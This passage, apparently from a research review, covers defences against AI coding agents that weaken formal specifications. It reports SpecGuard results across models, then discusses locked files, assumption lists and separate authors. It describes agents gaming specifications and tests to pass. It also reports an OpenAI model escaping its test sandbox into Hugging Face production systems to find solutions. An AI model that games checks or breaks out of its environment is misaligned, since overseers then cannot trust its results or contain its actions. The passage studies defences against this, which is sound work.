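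No program can both agree with the function and pass the test. The proof is easy because Lean only has to compute and compare particular values. The hard part is getting the function, the translated test and the connection right.

Biyani and Dvijotham altered the tests of 349 SWE-bench tasks to contradict their descriptions, and also ran SpecGuard on the original tasks to count false alarms:

| Model | Conflict proved | Conflict detected, with or without proof | Wrongly cleared | Inconclusive | False alarms |
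|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.1% | 57.0% | 8.1% | 34.9% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.0% | 70.5% | 4.3% | 25.2% | 3.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49.6% | 72.8% | 6.6% | 20.6% | 4.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 47.9% | 58.5% | 8.6% | 33.0% | 12.0% |

They also had GPT-5.6 Sol judge each task directly, taking the majority of five verdicts. It detected 60.2 percent of the defective tasks, slightly more than SpecGuard's 57.0 percent with the same model, and gave fewer false alarms. But it wrongly cleared the other 39.8 percent, nearly five times SpecGuard's rate. SpecGuard has the advantage of returning "inconclusive" when it can't reach a verdict, and its proofs give a reviewer something to inspect. It also cost less, at $0.26 per task compared with $0.84.

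Teams can also hold back the inconclusive tasks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, this would raise the total stopped to about 92 percent of the defective tasks, but also about 24 percent of the good ones.

These proofs, like all others in this field, depend on faithful translations. In a manual audit of 60 proved conflicts, 52 were faithful, 2 were weak and 6 were spurious. All 30 from the two Claude models were faithful. One proof was vacuous because the connecting code always reported a mismatch without checking what the test required, though the verdict happened to be right. SpecGuard also found conflicts in 9 of 22 real cases from GitHub, 8 of them with proofs. It wrongly cleared one case and was inconclusive on the other 12.

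SpecGuard would not catch the faulty sorting specification, because it is incomplete rather than contradictory: a normal sorting program satisfies both the developer's intention and the requirement of ascending order. The experiments measure how well SpecGuard finds defective tasks, not whether agents cheat less when a team uses it.

### Locked files, assumption lists and separate authors

Locking the specification is the most direct defence against weakening. DafnyCert, Djinnlang and Lean's comparator all check that the final statements match the originals. These tools work, but no published experiment seems to have given agents the same tasks with and without a lock. It isn't known how many agents would weaken an unlocked specification, or how many would exploit a gap in a locked one.

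The original has to be kept where the agent can't reach it, and making the file read-only may not be enough. Krentsel and colleagues report that during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its isolated environment and into Hugging Face's production systems to look for the test's solutions.

A locked specification can also be wrong, and the agent then needs an honest way to stop. The agents that formalised CPython could prove a property false instead of proving it true. A team could likewise accept a proved contradiction or counterexample as a success, so that an agent with an impossible task can succeed without cheating. This is a natural extension of SpecGuard, but nobody seems to have tested it as a defence.

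A list of assumptions helps reviewers notice preconditions that an agent has added. Hickey proposes an automatic check that rejects unproved axioms and other ways of skipping a proof, along with vacuity tests and tests that deliberately alter the program. Krentsel and colleagues propose a record that links each claim about the software to its assumptions, the people responsible for it, and the conditions that would make it invalid. The agent would also write monitors that check the assumptions while the program runs. Neither proposal has been tested experimentally. A list of assumptions would not expose `quickest`, because its proof has no preconditions and needs no extra axioms.

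Having different agents write the specification and the program removes one incentive to weaken the specification, since the agent that writes it gains nothing from an easier proof. Hickey would add an independent critic that writes examples from the original request and proves that the specification implies them, but this is also only a proposal. SpecGuard hides the tests from the agent that describes the intended behaviour, but the same model plays all three roles. Biyani and Dvijotham don't compare this setup with one in which a single agent sees everything.

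Wang, Chen and colleagues' experiment with C programs is the closest test of separation. Having models work out the conditions before seeing the code barely helped. One model still did both jobs, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from separate authors. But Krentsel and colleagues argue that extra reviewers who read the same incomplete documents may all miss the same omission. A separate coding agent given the faulty sorting specification could still write code that returns the empty list.

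They therefore suggest reversing the incentive by rewarding reviewers for finding programs that meet the requirements but defeat their purpose. A reviewer with this incentive would probably find `quickest` within seconds, and the developer could repair the specification before any real work began.

Jitskit's auditor is a partial implementation of this idea. Every few rounds, it reads the whole program, looks for behaviour that passes the tests but violates the intention, and adds tests to stop it. For all 18 specifications, the final programs passed all the original and added tests and were faster than the best existing database. Plain Claude Code did worse, but Jitskit also has separate agents for planning and criticism, so the comparison doesn't isolate the auditor's effect. A program with an exploit that the auditor missed would also count as a success.
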